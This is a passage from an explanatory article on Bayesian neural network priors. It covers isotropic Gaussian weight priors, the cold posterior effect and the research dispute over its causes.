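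The chosen process may give perpendicular inputs a correlation of 0.1, but a wide ReLU network without biases gives them 0.318 with one hidden layer and 0.605 with three. Adding biases raises both values. The chosen process may also have the same variance everywhere, whereas the variance of a ReLU network grows with the square of the input's length. Any agreement therefore holds only near the inputs used for the comparison. A better match requires a different activation function, dependent weights or a more flexible weight prior, all of which make the prior harder to interpret.

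### The dispute over isotropic Gaussian priors

An isotropic Gaussian prior makes all weights independent with the same variance. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this prior with variance 1 on ResNet-20, a residual convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images, and on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

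They first drew image classifiers from the prior and averaged each one's class probabilities over the training images. A typical classifier gave most of the probability to the same few classes for every image. The average over 100 draws was close to uniform, so the prior as a whole favoured no class.

They then sampled the posterior at a range of temperatures T:

```
p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)
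```

At T = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures sharpen it, as if each data point had occurred 1/T times. At T = 1, both the image classifier and the film-review classifier predicted worse than a single network trained by gradient descent. Temperatures below 1/10 improved the image classifier substantially, and the best range for film reviews was about 0.01 to 0.2. Researchers call this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. An exact posterior under a correct model should not need sharpening, so something in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling must have been wrong.

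Sharpening also changes the prior, because a normal density with variance 1 raised to the power 1/T has variance T. In a plain network of width 100, going from T = 1 to T = 0.02 reduces σ_w² from 100 to 2, the critical value. Some of the benefit of sharpening could therefore come from correcting the prior's scale. Wenzel and colleagues also found that the best temperature for fully connected networks fell as they added layers or units, and the prior output variance rises with both.

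They tested the scale explanation by repeating the image experiment with other weight variances. The best temperature was well below 1 for every variance, and at a variance of 0.001 the predictions were poor at all temperatures. They concluded that rescaling the normal prior does not remove the effect.

Wilson and Izmailov replied that the class probabilities were concentrated because the prior scale was badly chosen. With a weight standard deviation of 0.24, which corresponds to a common weight decay setting, sampled functions spread their probability over many classes. They also argued that the prior variance is a weak preference that data quickly override. They give the variance in the original experiment as 10, but Wenzel and colleagues state it as 1. Both values are far above 0.24² = 0.058, the weight variance that would preserve variance across layers in a plain fully connected ReLU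 network of width 35.

The reply explains why the sampled functions were so confident, but it does not fully explain why they assigned the same classes to all images. Scaling down the outputs makes the class probabilities more even but does not change which class is most probable. Whether two images get the same top class depends on the correlation between their outputs, which the weight variance does not affect in a ReLU network without biases.

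For two classes and two perpendicular inputs, a wide random network picks the same class with probability 1 − arccos(c)/π, where c is the correlation between its outputs at the two inputs. This probability is 71% with three hidden layers and 95% with 50. Wenzel and colleagues report that a He-scaled prior also gave concentrated draws, which fits this explanation. They used ResNet-20, which has residual connections and batch normalisation, so the figures for plain networks illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect in ResNet-20.

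### Is the prior the cause of the cold posterior effect?

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) studied the shape of the prior rather than its scale. In networks trained by gradient descent, they found that fully connected weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and that neighbouring convolutional weights were correlated. Priors with these features improved classification. Heavy-tailed priors also weakened the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks, but correlated priors slightly strengthened it in residual networks, so better predictions don't always come with a smaller cold posterior effect.

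Heavy-tailed weight priors also have some theoretical support. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that the posterior under such priors approaches the true function at the best possible worst-case rate as the amount of data grows.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) challenged the cold posterior effect itself. The researchers sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full dataset, which takes far more computation than small-batch methods but is more accurate. On versions of the same two tasks, the posterior at T = 1 beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.

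They then ran the original inference code and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. Augmentation trains the network on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, which the usual likelihood cannot count correctly. This explains the image result well but the film review result less well, because Wenzel and colleagues used a standard likelihood there and still found a benefit from sharpening. Nabarro and colleagues (2022) later found the effect even with a principled treatment of augmentation.

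Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven low-compute approximations to the posterior on three image datasets, without data augmentation. They tested each with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, as far as the method allowed, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The prior family made little difference. Lowering the temperature strongly benefited mean-field variational methods, while methods that train several networks and push them apart needed it much less.

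Their result means that approximate inference can cause the effect without augmentation, which fits the tendency of wide mean-field networks to fall back on the prior. The choice of prior may still matter. Cheng and colleagues held the scale of each prior fixed across experiments, so they compared the shapes of the priors, not their output variances.

Kobialka and colleagues defend isotropic Gaussians on different grounds. A prior that treats all weights alike preserves the symmetry between hidden units. They argue that the posterior of a network with spare units resembles the prior because the data don't constrain the weights in many directions. In a local Gaussian approximation, the posterior variance in those directions equals the prior variance.

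Their experiments with up to 10 million posterior samples support this picture, and prediction quality levelled off after 10 to 20 independent chains. The argument concerns the shape of the prior and does not determine its variance. If anything, it makes the choice of variance more important, because the data never correct the prior in redundant directions.

### What researchers use now

Isotropic Gaussians are still the usual choice. Cheng and colleagues call them the standard in modern Bayesian neural networks, and Arnstad and colleagues say the same of many applications. Fortuin describes the standard Gaussian as the default, but according to Arnstad and colleagues, the standard deviation typically scales inversely with the square root of the layer width, which keeps σ_w² fixed.

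Coulson and Wells still used a weight variance of 1 in their 2026 simulations, where it gives an average output variance of 100 at an input of length 1. None of these papers counts the priors used in applied work, so it is unclear how often practitioners still use standard normal weights in wide networks.
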